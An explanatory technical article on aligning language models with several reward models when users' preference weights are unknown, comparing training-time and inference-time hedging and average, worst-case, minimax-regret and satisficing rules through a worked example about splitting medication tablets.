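# Aligning language models with reward models when users' preference weights are unknown

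## Reward models, preference weights and two times to hedge

A reward model is a learned function that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, as a substitute for human judgement. Developers use these scores to adjust a language model or to choose among its outputs. One score is often not enough, because a developer may care about several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or may serve groups of users who disagree about what a good answer is. The developer can then train one reward model for each criterion or group. Combining the scores requires preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent how much each criterion matters to a given user. These weights are often unknown when the model has to answer. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to hedge against this uncertainty by looking for models, or single responses, that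 remain acceptable across a range of possible weights.

On a Sunday evening, a user whose prescription has run out asks how to divide some old, higher-strength tablets of the same drug so that they last until Monday. Full instructions answer the question but do the most damage if the user has misread the label. A referral to an on-call pharmacist is safe but tells the user very little. A nurse would probably want the instructions, while someone less sure of the label might prefer a more cautious answer, and the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) describe the same conflict in general terms in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*: safety should always be considered, but nobody wants a model so cautious that it refuses to provide any information.

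### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models come from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find such relative judgements easier to supply than expert demonstrations of a good answer. To turn the choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

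$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-reward response about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimizes

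$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in September 2026), this is still the most common kind of reward model. It is a simplification, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

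Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, so training cannot determine the level of the scores. The same is true if the added amount varies from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) contains a short proof of this and shows that the shift does change the loss when the reward model is fitted to numerical ratings by regression, because the ratings fix a level for each prompt.

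For a single reward model this freedom does not matter, since the ranking of responses to a prompt stays the same. With two reward models, a harmlessness score of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of 0.7 do not by themselves show that a response is weaker on harmlessness, because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. Any method that finds a response's lowest score makes this comparison, so it relies on a calibration that does not come from the pairwise data.

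### From one score to a policy

Once a reward model exists, the obvious next step is to train the language model to score highly on it. Here it helps to think of the language model as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Pushing the score up without limit works badly. The reward model has seen only a certain range of text, and a policy that wanders outside that range can collect high scores for poor answers. Developers therefore charge the policy for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before the alignment step:

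$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and the objective averages it over prompts. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. The procedure of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

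The objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term out as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and combine it with the reward; for each prompt the expression becomes a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In words, the optimum takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that scores 0.1 more than another has its odds against that other response multiplied by about 2.7; if $\beta$ is 1, the factor is only about 1.1. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes $Z(x)$ and leaves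 the policy alone.

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, gets around the sum. They solve the formula for the reward, which comes out as the sum of two terms. One is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which compares the probability that the optimal policy gives the response with the probability that the reference model gives it. The other is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. They then put this sum into the Bradley-Terry model. Since only differences matter there, the troublesome $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

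$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest adjustments where the policy's ranking is most wrong. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, since the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's implicitly defines one.

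The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant. He reports that methods based on reinforcement learning have continued to outperform it, though they cost more. One explanation he considers is that DPO learns from responses written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Either kind of preference training is now one of several stages in training a large model, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

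### Choosing instead of training

A reward model can also do its work without any change to the policy. In best-of-K (many papers write best-of-N), the system samples $K$ responses from the reference model, scores each, and returns

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} r(x,y_k).$$

Best-of-K leaves the model's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of text that reaches the user, because high-scoring responses arrive more often than they would from the reference model alone. We can therefore compare it with a trained policy by how much reward each gains for a given KL divergence. The exact optimum of the objective above does best in this comparison by definition. In practice, according to *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), best-of-K comes remarkably close to that optimum and often beats more elaborate methods that try to solve the reinforcement learning problem. However,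 it requires generating $K$ responses to deliver one. Lambert mentions that the more expensive tiers of chat services often use related techniques.

### Several scores and one set of weights

Everything so far assumes one reward function. Safety researchers found this restrictive early on, because an annotator who must pick the better of two responses has to decide privately how much a risk counts against a useful answer. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained a model on each. In the *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) experiments, policies trained on the separated judgements did significantly better than policies trained on a single combined preference. Neither project had to choose weights in advance. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, but it offers no formal guarantee on how likely the finished model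 is to respect that limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to provide one.

A limit of that kind is itself a decision about how much harm to tolerate, and it applies to every user alike. The more general device is a weighted score. With $G$ criteria and a reward model $r_g$ for each, a user with weights $w=(w_1,\dots,w_G)$ values a response at

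$$R_w(x,y)=\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g\, r_g(x,y),\qquad w_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g=1.$$

The set of all weights that meet these two conditions is a simplex. For two criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, it is a line segment. A user at one end cares only about helpfulness, a user at the other cares only about harmlessness, and users who care about both fall in between. For three criteria it is a triangle. Son and colleagues test their method with up to ten criteria, where nine weights are free to vary.

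If the weights were known, one could replace $r$ with $R_w$ in the KL-regularized objective, or in best-of-K, and proceed as before. The arbitrary zero points would not matter, because shifting one criterion's scores for a prompt shifts $R_w$ by the same amount for every response. The units do matter, because doubling all the harmlessness scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight on harmlessness and then rescaling the weights to sum to one, so saying that a user "puts 30% on safety" is meaningful only once the scales are fixed.

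The same notation covers groups of users, where $r_g$ is now the reward function that members of group $g$ share. Pooling everyone's comparisons to fit a single reward model still weights the groups, but implicitly, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows. The pooled preference probability is an average of the groups' own probabilities, each weighted by the group's share of the feedback. A group that supplied 10% of the comparisons gets a weight of 0.1, regardless of who uses the model today. Similarly, when annotators give a single overall verdict, their private trade-offs between criteria become the reward model's trade-offs.

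The model might produce four candidate responses to the user with the old tablets. Response A gives full instructions for dividing the tablets, with almost no warning. B explains in general terms why strength matters and suggests phoning a pharmacist. C gives most of the instructions but first tells the user what to check on the label. D declines and gives the number of an out-of-hours service. The scores below are invented and assume that the two reward models share a scale on which higher is always better.

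| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.550 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.400 |

With a weight of one half on each criterion, A comes first with a score of $0.5\times 0.90+0.5\times 0.30=0.60$. The order on harmlessness is the reverse of the order on helpfulness, so the choice depends on the weights, and equal weights are still a guess about this user. To avoid relying on that guess, a developer has to decide which weights to treat as possible (the uncertainty set) and how to compare responses across them, for instance by their worst score or their largest regret.

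### Before deployment or at inference

There is also the question of when to hedge. One option is to do it before deployment, by fine-tuning or merging models so that the resulting policy is itself the hedge. MaxMin-RLHF is an example. Chakraborty and colleagues keep the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but they learn several reward models in the second step and then train one policy with an eye to the group it serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do the equivalent for DPO: during training their method shifts weight towards the groups on which the policy's loss is high. (Their acronym, GRPO, now more often refers to an unrelated algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization; GR-DPO, their label for the version with the DPO loss, avoids the confusion.)

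These are "pre-training" methods only in the sense that they are applied before deployment. In machine learning, pre-training normally refers to the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict raw text, and both methods start from a model that has already completed that stage. Ramesh and colleagues cite some work on making pre-training itself robust, which aims at good performance over a wide range of topics, but that work doesn't address the question about users' priorities.

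The other option is to leave the parameters fixed and hedge at inference, by choosing among sampled responses or parts of responses. At each step, Son and colleagues' Robust Multi-Objective Decoding samples several candidate continuations, scores each on every criterion, and selects one using weights it computes at that step. When each continuation is a complete response, the method reduces to a robust version of best-of-K.

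Hedging during training requires a fine-tuning run, after which each response takes no more compute than an ordinary one. If the developer later adds a criterion or changes their mind about which users are plausible, the model needs training again. Hedging at inference accommodates such changes with much less compute, which is the main advantage that Son and colleagues claim for their approach, but every prompt then requires extra sampling and scoring. Choosing once among eight complete responses using three criteria takes 24 evaluations. Selection is also limited to the candidates that the reference model generates. If none of them is both useful and careful about the tablets, no selection rule can find such an answer, whereas fine-tuning can make one more likely.

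## What each method assumes about possible users

To protect the user with the old tablets, a developer must first decide who else might have typed the same prompt. A method designed for two groups offers no protection to users outside them, but trying to cover every conceivable taste may lead to an answer that nobody likes much. The developer's decision defines the uncertainty set, which may contain weights, reward functions or data distributions. Most methods use one of five kinds of set.

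| Uncertainty set | What may vary | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled groups | Which of several known groups the user belongs to | How well does the model serve the group it serves worst? |
| Hidden groups | Which pattern of choices the user shares, when an algorithm has to find the patterns in the comparisons | How well does the model serve people with the least well-served pattern? |
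| All weights over a fixed list of criteria | How much the user cares about each criterion | Is the answer acceptable whatever the user's priorities among these criteria? |
| A ball of distributions around the preference data | The mix of prompts and preferences after deployment, within a set distance of the data | Would the policy still do well if the data had been somewhat different? |
| Several reward models that fit the same data | Which learned scoring function is right | Does the answer score well under every scoring function that the data leave open? |

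GR-DPO needs each comparison in its training data to be labelled with the group it came from. MaxMin-RLHF can estimate hidden groups from the comparisons. Son and colleagues' decoding method allows any weights on its listed criteria and needs no information about the user. A ball of distributions covers modest shifts in who gives feedback and what they ask, and requires no defined groups.

The last row can apply even when there are many comparisons, because they may not settle what the reward model should be. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example. Annotators prefer response $i$ to response $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ to $j$ only 2% of the time, and nobody has compared $i$ with $j$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the odds of $i$ against $j$ are $99 \times (0.02/0.98) \approx 2$, and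 about 67% of annotators should prefer $i$. If two training runs instead learn 99.99% and 98.01% for the first preference, each within about 1% of the data, the first model predicts that 99.5% of annotators prefer $i$ to $j$ and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Small errors matter this much only when some preferences are close to unanimous.

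### Unknown users and faulty reward models

Taking the lowest of several reward models' scores can address either differences between people or errors in the models. If each model represents a different group, each score may be correct for its own group even when the scores differ. But when models trained on the same comparisons to estimate the same quantity give different scores, at least some of them are wrong.

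Suppose three reward models give response E scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.35, and give response F scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.62. If all three estimate the same quantity, the 0.95 is probably a mistake. A developer who relied on the first model alone would choose E. A pessimistic developer, who compares the lowest scores (0.30 for E and 0.55 for F), would choose F and avoid the mistake. If each model instead represents the preferences of a different group of users, the 0.95 may be accurate. Choosing F is then a compromise between the groups rather than a correction, and the first group gets a response it likes less.

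Pessimism works well against reward-model error because a policy trained against one reward model drifts towards responses that the model overrates. If several models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates will usually get a lower score from another, and using the lowest score removes the incentive to produce it. A response that deserves its high score should score well under all of them.

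*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this idea that takes less memory and training time. It replaced three separate reward models with three small scoring layers, or heads, on one shared language model, and used the lowest of the three scores. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and a larger reward model with 6.7 billion stood in for human judgement. When the policy was trained against a single reward model, the larger model's score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The three heads reduced this decline about as much as three full reward models did.

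Taking the minimum across the ensemble cannot reveal an error that every member makes, and models that share data and most of their parameters are likely to share errors. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work by Gleave and Irving found disagreement between heads on a shared model to be only weakly related to actual error. They suspect the results differ because the earlier work used summarization and theirs used more open-ended instructions. Their own experiment was small by current standards and involved no human judges.

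The same architecture can also represent different users. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train many heads on pooled preference data and treat them as different valid readings of it. They argue that averaging the heads can hide differences that matter to a particular person, so they use a few of that person's choices to decide which heads to give more weight. Once those choices are available, taking the minimum reward across the heads would be a poor use of the ensemble.

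A developer who isn't sure whether the problem is reward-model error or uncertainty about what the user wants can ask what would reduce it. More comparisons from the same population should reduce reward-model error. But a nurse and an anxious patient would still want different answers, so the developer needs to learn something about the person asking to narrow down which answer they want.

### Allowing every weighting

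The set of all weights sounds like the most neutral choice, because it rules out no combination of priorities. It has a simple and rather severe consequence. Take a fixed response $y$ and let $m=\min_g r_g(x,y)$ be its lowest score on any criterion. Every score is at least $m$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g\,r_g(x,y)\;\ge\;\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g\,m\;=\;m.$$

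No weighting can bring the total below $m$. One weighting does reach it: put a weight of one on a criterion where the response scores $m$, and zero on all the others. Therefore

$$\min_{w}\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g\,r_g(x,y)=\min_{g} r_g(x,y),$$

where the minimum on the left runs over the whole simplex. The worst weights for a given response lie at a corner of the simplex. The proof works equally well for a policy if each $r_g$ stands for the policy's average score on criterion $g$.

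If every weighting is allowed, the worst case for a response is therefore a user who cares only about the criterion on which it scores lowest. For response A to the question about the tablets, that user cares only about harmlessness, and for D, only about helpfulness. The lowest scores are 0.30 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D, so the worst-case rule chooses B, the general explanation with a suggestion to phone a pharmacist. But no user with fixed weights would rank B first. Users who put less than about 29% of their weight on helpfulness prefer D, those between 29% and 33% prefer C, and those above 33% prefer A.

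Some of these corner users are implausible, since a person with no interest in a helpful answer is unlikely to have asked the question. Son and colleagues can soften the effect with a parameter $\lambda$, which sets how much the criterion scores count relative to staying close to the reference model. They show that their method produces nearly equal weights when $\lambda$ is low and puts most of the weight on one criterion when it is high. The parameter changes how much the method prioritizes the worst-served user, but extreme users remain in the uncertainty set.

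A developer can exclude extreme users by setting a minimum for each weight. If the minimum is 0.3 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, helpfulness can have any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and harmlessness gets the rest. The worst case for each response then puts a weight of 0.7 on its lower score and 0.3 on its higher one.

| Response | Lowest score, all weights | Lowest score, each weight at least 0.3 |
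|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.480 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.465 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.490 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.320 |

The choice moves from B to C, which gives most of the instructions after telling the user what to check on the label. In general, a floor of $\varepsilon$ on each of $G$ criteria gives every criterion its $\varepsilon$ and leaves $1-G\varepsilon$ to distribute. The worst case puts all of the remainder on the lowest score:

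$$\min_{w_g\ge\varepsilon}\sum_g w_g r_g=(1-G\varepsilon)\min_g r_g+G\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_g r_g .$$

This blends the lowest score with the equally weighted average. With no floor it equals the lowest score, and with the largest possible floor, $1/G$, it equals the average. In the example, B wins for floors below 0.2, C wins between 0.2 and one third, and A wins above one third. At 0.3, C beats A by only 0.01. A developer who sets the floor at 0.35 instead would send the user full instructions with almost no warning, so the choice of floor needs some support from evidence about real users.

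### Do demographic labels predict preferences?

Demographic labels are an obvious possible source of that evidence, since developers and survey companies often already have them. They would also supply the tags needed for labelled groups. Son and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as reasons for caution about using them.

*Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of people who had the same demographic traits and had answered the same American opinion surveys. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The scores clustered around 0.5 according to the main text, or 0.4 according to a figure caption, so people with matching profiles still disagreed a good deal. The paper also tested how well a GPT-3 model could predict individuals' answers.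 The model was right 43% of the time with no information about the person and 47% with their demographics and political ideology. Eight relevant past answers, without any demographics, helped more, raising accuracy to 52%, and all the information together gave 54%.

*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same surveys to look for groups that labels might miss. It placed people in a 16-dimensional space based on their answers, with similar opinions close together, and divided them into six clusters. Each cluster mixed several demographic groups. Across four language models, steering the model with a person's own position predicted 60–62% of their answers, compared with 54–56% for the centre of their cluster and 53–56% for the average position of their political party. The six clusters beat the party label by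 only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points and fell 4 to 7 points short of the individual positions. This suggests that hidden groups, like labels, may miss important differences between individuals, although the paper reports better accuracy with more clusters. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports more encouraging results for hidden groups. Short written descriptions of a rater's values carried more information than demographics, and clusters based on those descriptions explained more than the most predictive demographic labels.

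Both studies from 2023 used models that are now old, and prompting a model with a label tests what the model already associates with that label. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training would help. The study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged qualities such as politeness and offensiveness in short texts. When the model had already seen ratings by the same person, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. Adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number brought no substantial further gain. The gain from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which worked like an identification number. For people the model had not seen before, demographics barely improved predictions.

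Demographic labels may also do harm. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open-weight models to rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, with and without instructions to answer as a member of a given demographic group. They compared the distribution of each model's predicted ratings with the distribution of ratings from real members of the group. Without any demographic information, the models came closest to White, college-educated annotators. Adding a profile tended to move the predictions closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests instruction tuning as a possible cause. A developer who used such simulated ratings to build a reward model for a minority group could therefore end up protecting preferences that its members don't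 hold.

Answering opinion surveys and rating offensiveness are different tasks from choosing between a chatbot's answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) test such choices more directly in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years before, and each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model's prompt included either the person's demographics or a summary of their known preferences, and which of the two it included made little difference. Participants preferred models fine-tuned on the earlier ratings, but a version trained on each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings together.

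The PRISM-X result weakens the case for assuming that a more detailed description of users will automatically produce better answers. It doesn't show that people want the same things, because the fine-tuning method may have failed to learn real differences. The main difficulty for a labelled-group method is disagreement within each group. Such a method doesn't need to predict every individual, but it protects the group's average preferences, which may be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

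### Cases that strain the sets

Changing the weights cannot account for a criterion that has no score. Suppose the user with the tablets reads English poorly and mainly needs simple wording. If two responses have the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores but one is much easier to read, they tie under every weighting, so enlarging the set of weights does not help. Lee and colleagues make the same point about ensembles, where reweighting cannot recover a user's preferences that lie outside what the heads can jointly represent. In one of their tests, reweighting towards harmlessness raised the ensemble's accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a reward model fine-tuned for harmlessness reached 73.3%. The gap may be partly due to the small number of examples they used to choose the weights.

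People can only express preferences that the options allow, which limits methods that learn groups from people's choices instead of starting from a list. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses prepared to reflect different values, and opinions varied widely within every country. The study also sampled ordinary responses from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one that leaned towards traditional values, and only 30% included one that put security ahead of self-expression. Standard alignment methods could not learn these preferences even from PRISM, the varied dataset behind PRISM-X, which may be one reason why individual fine-tuning gained so little there. Simply asking one model for four responses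 that represented diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

A developer adds a reward model for "completeness" that gives exactly the same scores as helpfulness. Under the full set of weights, this changes nothing, because repeating a score doesn't change the minimum. Under restricted weights, the ranking can change. With a floor of 0.3 on each of the three criteria, helpfulness and its copy together receive at least 0.6 of the weight, so harmlessness can receive at most 0.4. Response A, the unguarded instructions, now has the highest worst-case score, 0.66, and C falls to second place with 0.58, even though the responses are the same and the developer hasn't decided that safety matters less.

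Near-duplicate reward models cause problems even without a floor. If two reward models estimate the same score with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower of the two estimates is on average about $0.56\sigma$ below the true score. A criterion with two noisy reward models therefore looks worse than an equally good criterion with one, and a worst-case method will emphasize it too much.

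**A tiny or malicious group.** The worst-case rule ignores group size, so it protects a minority that an average would overlook, but it also gives a few pranksters the same power. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness can be treated as the reward functions of two groups. Suppose a third group wants dangerous instructions without warnings and scores A, B, C and D at 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The lowest scores become 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0, so the rule now chooses A. A developer can exclude such a group if it is labelled, but the decision is harder with hidden groups because a coordinated campaign and a sincere minority can produce similar patterns of choices. A fixed list of criteria is safer against such groups because malicious users can shift the weights but cannot add a criterion that rewards harm.

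An honest group can also gain too much influence if it is small, because its reward model is trained on little data and an unusually low score may be an estimation error. Merging the group with a larger one reduces this error but hides the preferences that made the group worth separating.

**A user who belongs to two groups.** If the user's reward function is a weighted average of the two groups' functions, the proof above still applies, and no response can score lower for them than it does for the worse-served group. But belonging to both groups can also create priorities that neither group has. A nurse who is treating herself may need a warning about self-medication that neither nurses nor patients in general look for. Defining a separate group for each combination leaves little data for each one. The four traits that Occhipinti and colleagues recorded allow 144 complete profiles, but each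 text had only about six ratings, so the researchers combined at most two traits. Longer descriptions don't solve the problem for prompted models either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) found across five tasks that agreement with human annotators was highest when the prompt contained one to three informative traits, and lower when it contained all of them.

**Weights that change with the prompt.** The same person may want cautious answers about medication and blunt ones about a cover letter. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) measured how often a fact about a user is relevant to a given prompt. Three annotators judged 3,973 pairings of a fact with a prompt and found the fact relevant in only about 20% of them. Language models given the same task marked 40–60% as relevant, so a system that relies on their judgments may apply a user's known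 preferences to prompts where they are irrelevant.

A method that compares averages over many prompts can fail such a user. For example, a policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness on one prompt, and the reverse on another. It averages 0.6 on both criteria, so any user with fixed weights gets an average of 0.6. But a user who wants safety on the first prompt and help on the second gets 0.3 both times. Son and colleagues' method covers this user because it computes new weights while generating each response. GR-DPO measures each group's loss over the training data, where a good result on one prompt can offset a bad one on another.

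## What it means to hedge: averages, worst cases and regret

After deciding which weights are possible, the developer still needs to choose an answer for the user with the old tablets, which requires a rule for comparing responses across those weights. Most hedging methods use one of four rules or a blend of them.

The average rule picks the response with the highest mean score over the users the developer expects. The weighted score $R_w$ is linear in the weights, so averaging a response's score over many users gives the same number as scoring it once at their average weights $\bar w$:

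$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[R_w(x,y)\big]=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\bar w_g\,r_g(x,y).$$

The developer needs only the mean of the users' weights and can ignore how widely they vary.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the response whose lowest score over the uncertainty set $W$ is highest. It does not require a mean.

Minimax regret compares each response with the other responses that were available. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define it for a system that knows only that a user's utility function lies in some set. When the unknown is a set of weights, the regret of a response is its shortfall from the best candidate for those weights:

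$$\mathrm{Reg}(y,w)=\max_{y'}R_w(x,y')-R_w(x,y).$$

The maximum regret of $y$ is its largest shortfall over all weights in $W$, and the rule picks the response with the smallest maximum regret.

The satisficing rule uses no weights. The developer chooses one primary criterion and sets a minimum level $\tau_g$ for some or all of the others, then picks the response with the highest $r_1(x,y)$ among those that meet every minimum, $r_g(x,y)\ge\tau_g$. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on how people settle for options that are good enough.

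The first three rules disagree about the tablets when every weighting is possible.

| Response | Average, equal weights | Lowest score | Regret if only helpfulness counts | Regret if only harmlessness counts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.550 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

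The average rule chooses A, the full instructions with almost no warning. The worst-case rule chooses B, the general explanation, because it has the best guaranteed score. Minimax regret chooses C, which gives most of the instructions after a check of the label, because no user loses more than 0.20 by receiving it. A user who wants only help loses 0.40 by getting B instead of A. Satisficing can produce any of the four. With helpfulness as the primary criterion, it selects A at a harmlessness threshold of 0.30, C at 0.40, B at 0.45 and D at 0.60.

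### The largest regret is also at a corner

The table lists regret for only two kinds of user, those who care about a single criterion. These are enough. Let $M_g=\max_{y'}r_g(x,y')$ be the best score that any candidate achieves on criterion $g$. For any weights $w$ and any rival response $y'$,

$$\sum_g w_g\big(r_g(x,y')-r_g(x,y)\big)\;\le\;\sum_g w_g\big(M_g-r_g(x,y)\big)\;\le\;\max_g\big(M_g-r_g(x,y)\big).$$

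The first step holds because no rival scores above $M_g$ on any criterion, and the second because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. A user who puts all the weight on the criterion with the largest gap has exactly that much regret, so

$$\max_{w}\mathrm{Reg}(y,w)=\max_g\big(M_g-r_g(x,y)\big).$$

Minimax regret is therefore the worst-case rule applied after subtracting the best score available on each criterion from every score on that criterion. It needs no more reward-model evaluations than the worst-case rule does.

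If the developer restricts the weights to a set with flat sides, a response's largest regret occurs at a corner of that set, because regret is the maximum of several linear functions of the weights. Minimax regret can then be less cautious than the worst-case rule. With a floor of 0.3 on each weight, the worst-case rule chooses C, as calculated earlier, but minimax regret chooses A. When helpfulness has a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.48 and the best response scores 0.49. When helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, A is the best response. A's largest regret is therefore 0.01, compared with 0.11 for C.

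The calculation is easy because the list of candidates is short. It becomes much harder in a Markov decision process, which models an agent that takes a sequence of actions and collects rewards along the way. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) points out that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret in such a process is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

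A policy can also hedge by choosing among responses at random. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that hedging between possibilities generally requires some randomness. A policy that sends C 57% of the time and D 43% of the time averages about 0.486 on both criteria, more than the 0.45 that B guarantees. No mixture of the four responses lowers the largest regret below C's 0.20. The higher guarantee also holds only on average, and a user who receives D still gets little more than a phone number.

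### Arguments for and against the rules

A developer with good information about users' weights has a strong reason to choose responses by their average score. This gives the highest total benefit over many requests. It also gives the lowest average regret, because each user's best available score is the same whichever response the developer picks. The usual objection is about who bears the losses. If a change improves responses by 0.05 for 90% of users and worsens them by 0.40 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.005, so the rule favours the change.

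Social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences into one decision, offers an egalitarian alternative that judges an option by how the worst-off person fares. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to this principle in support of MaxMin-RLHF. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would guard against ending up at the bottom. The economist John Harsanyi replied that they should treat every place as equally likely and maximize the average. They disagreed about whether complete ignorance justifies equal probabilities, and a developer who knows nothing about a user's weights faces much the same question.

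The egalitarian argument is about people, so it supports the worst-case rule better when each reward function represents a group of users. A low score then means that actual users receive poor answers. When the reward functions represent criteria, a harmlessness score of 0.30 describes only one aspect of an answer, and many users would accept that score in return for more help. Only the corner user, who cares about nothing but harmlessness, has a welfare of 0.30, and that user may not exist.

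Researchers who prefer regret often object that the worst-case rule is too conservative. Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that minimax regret counts a low value under some reward function against a policy only if another policy would have done better under that function, while the worst-case rule counts it even if nothing better was possible.

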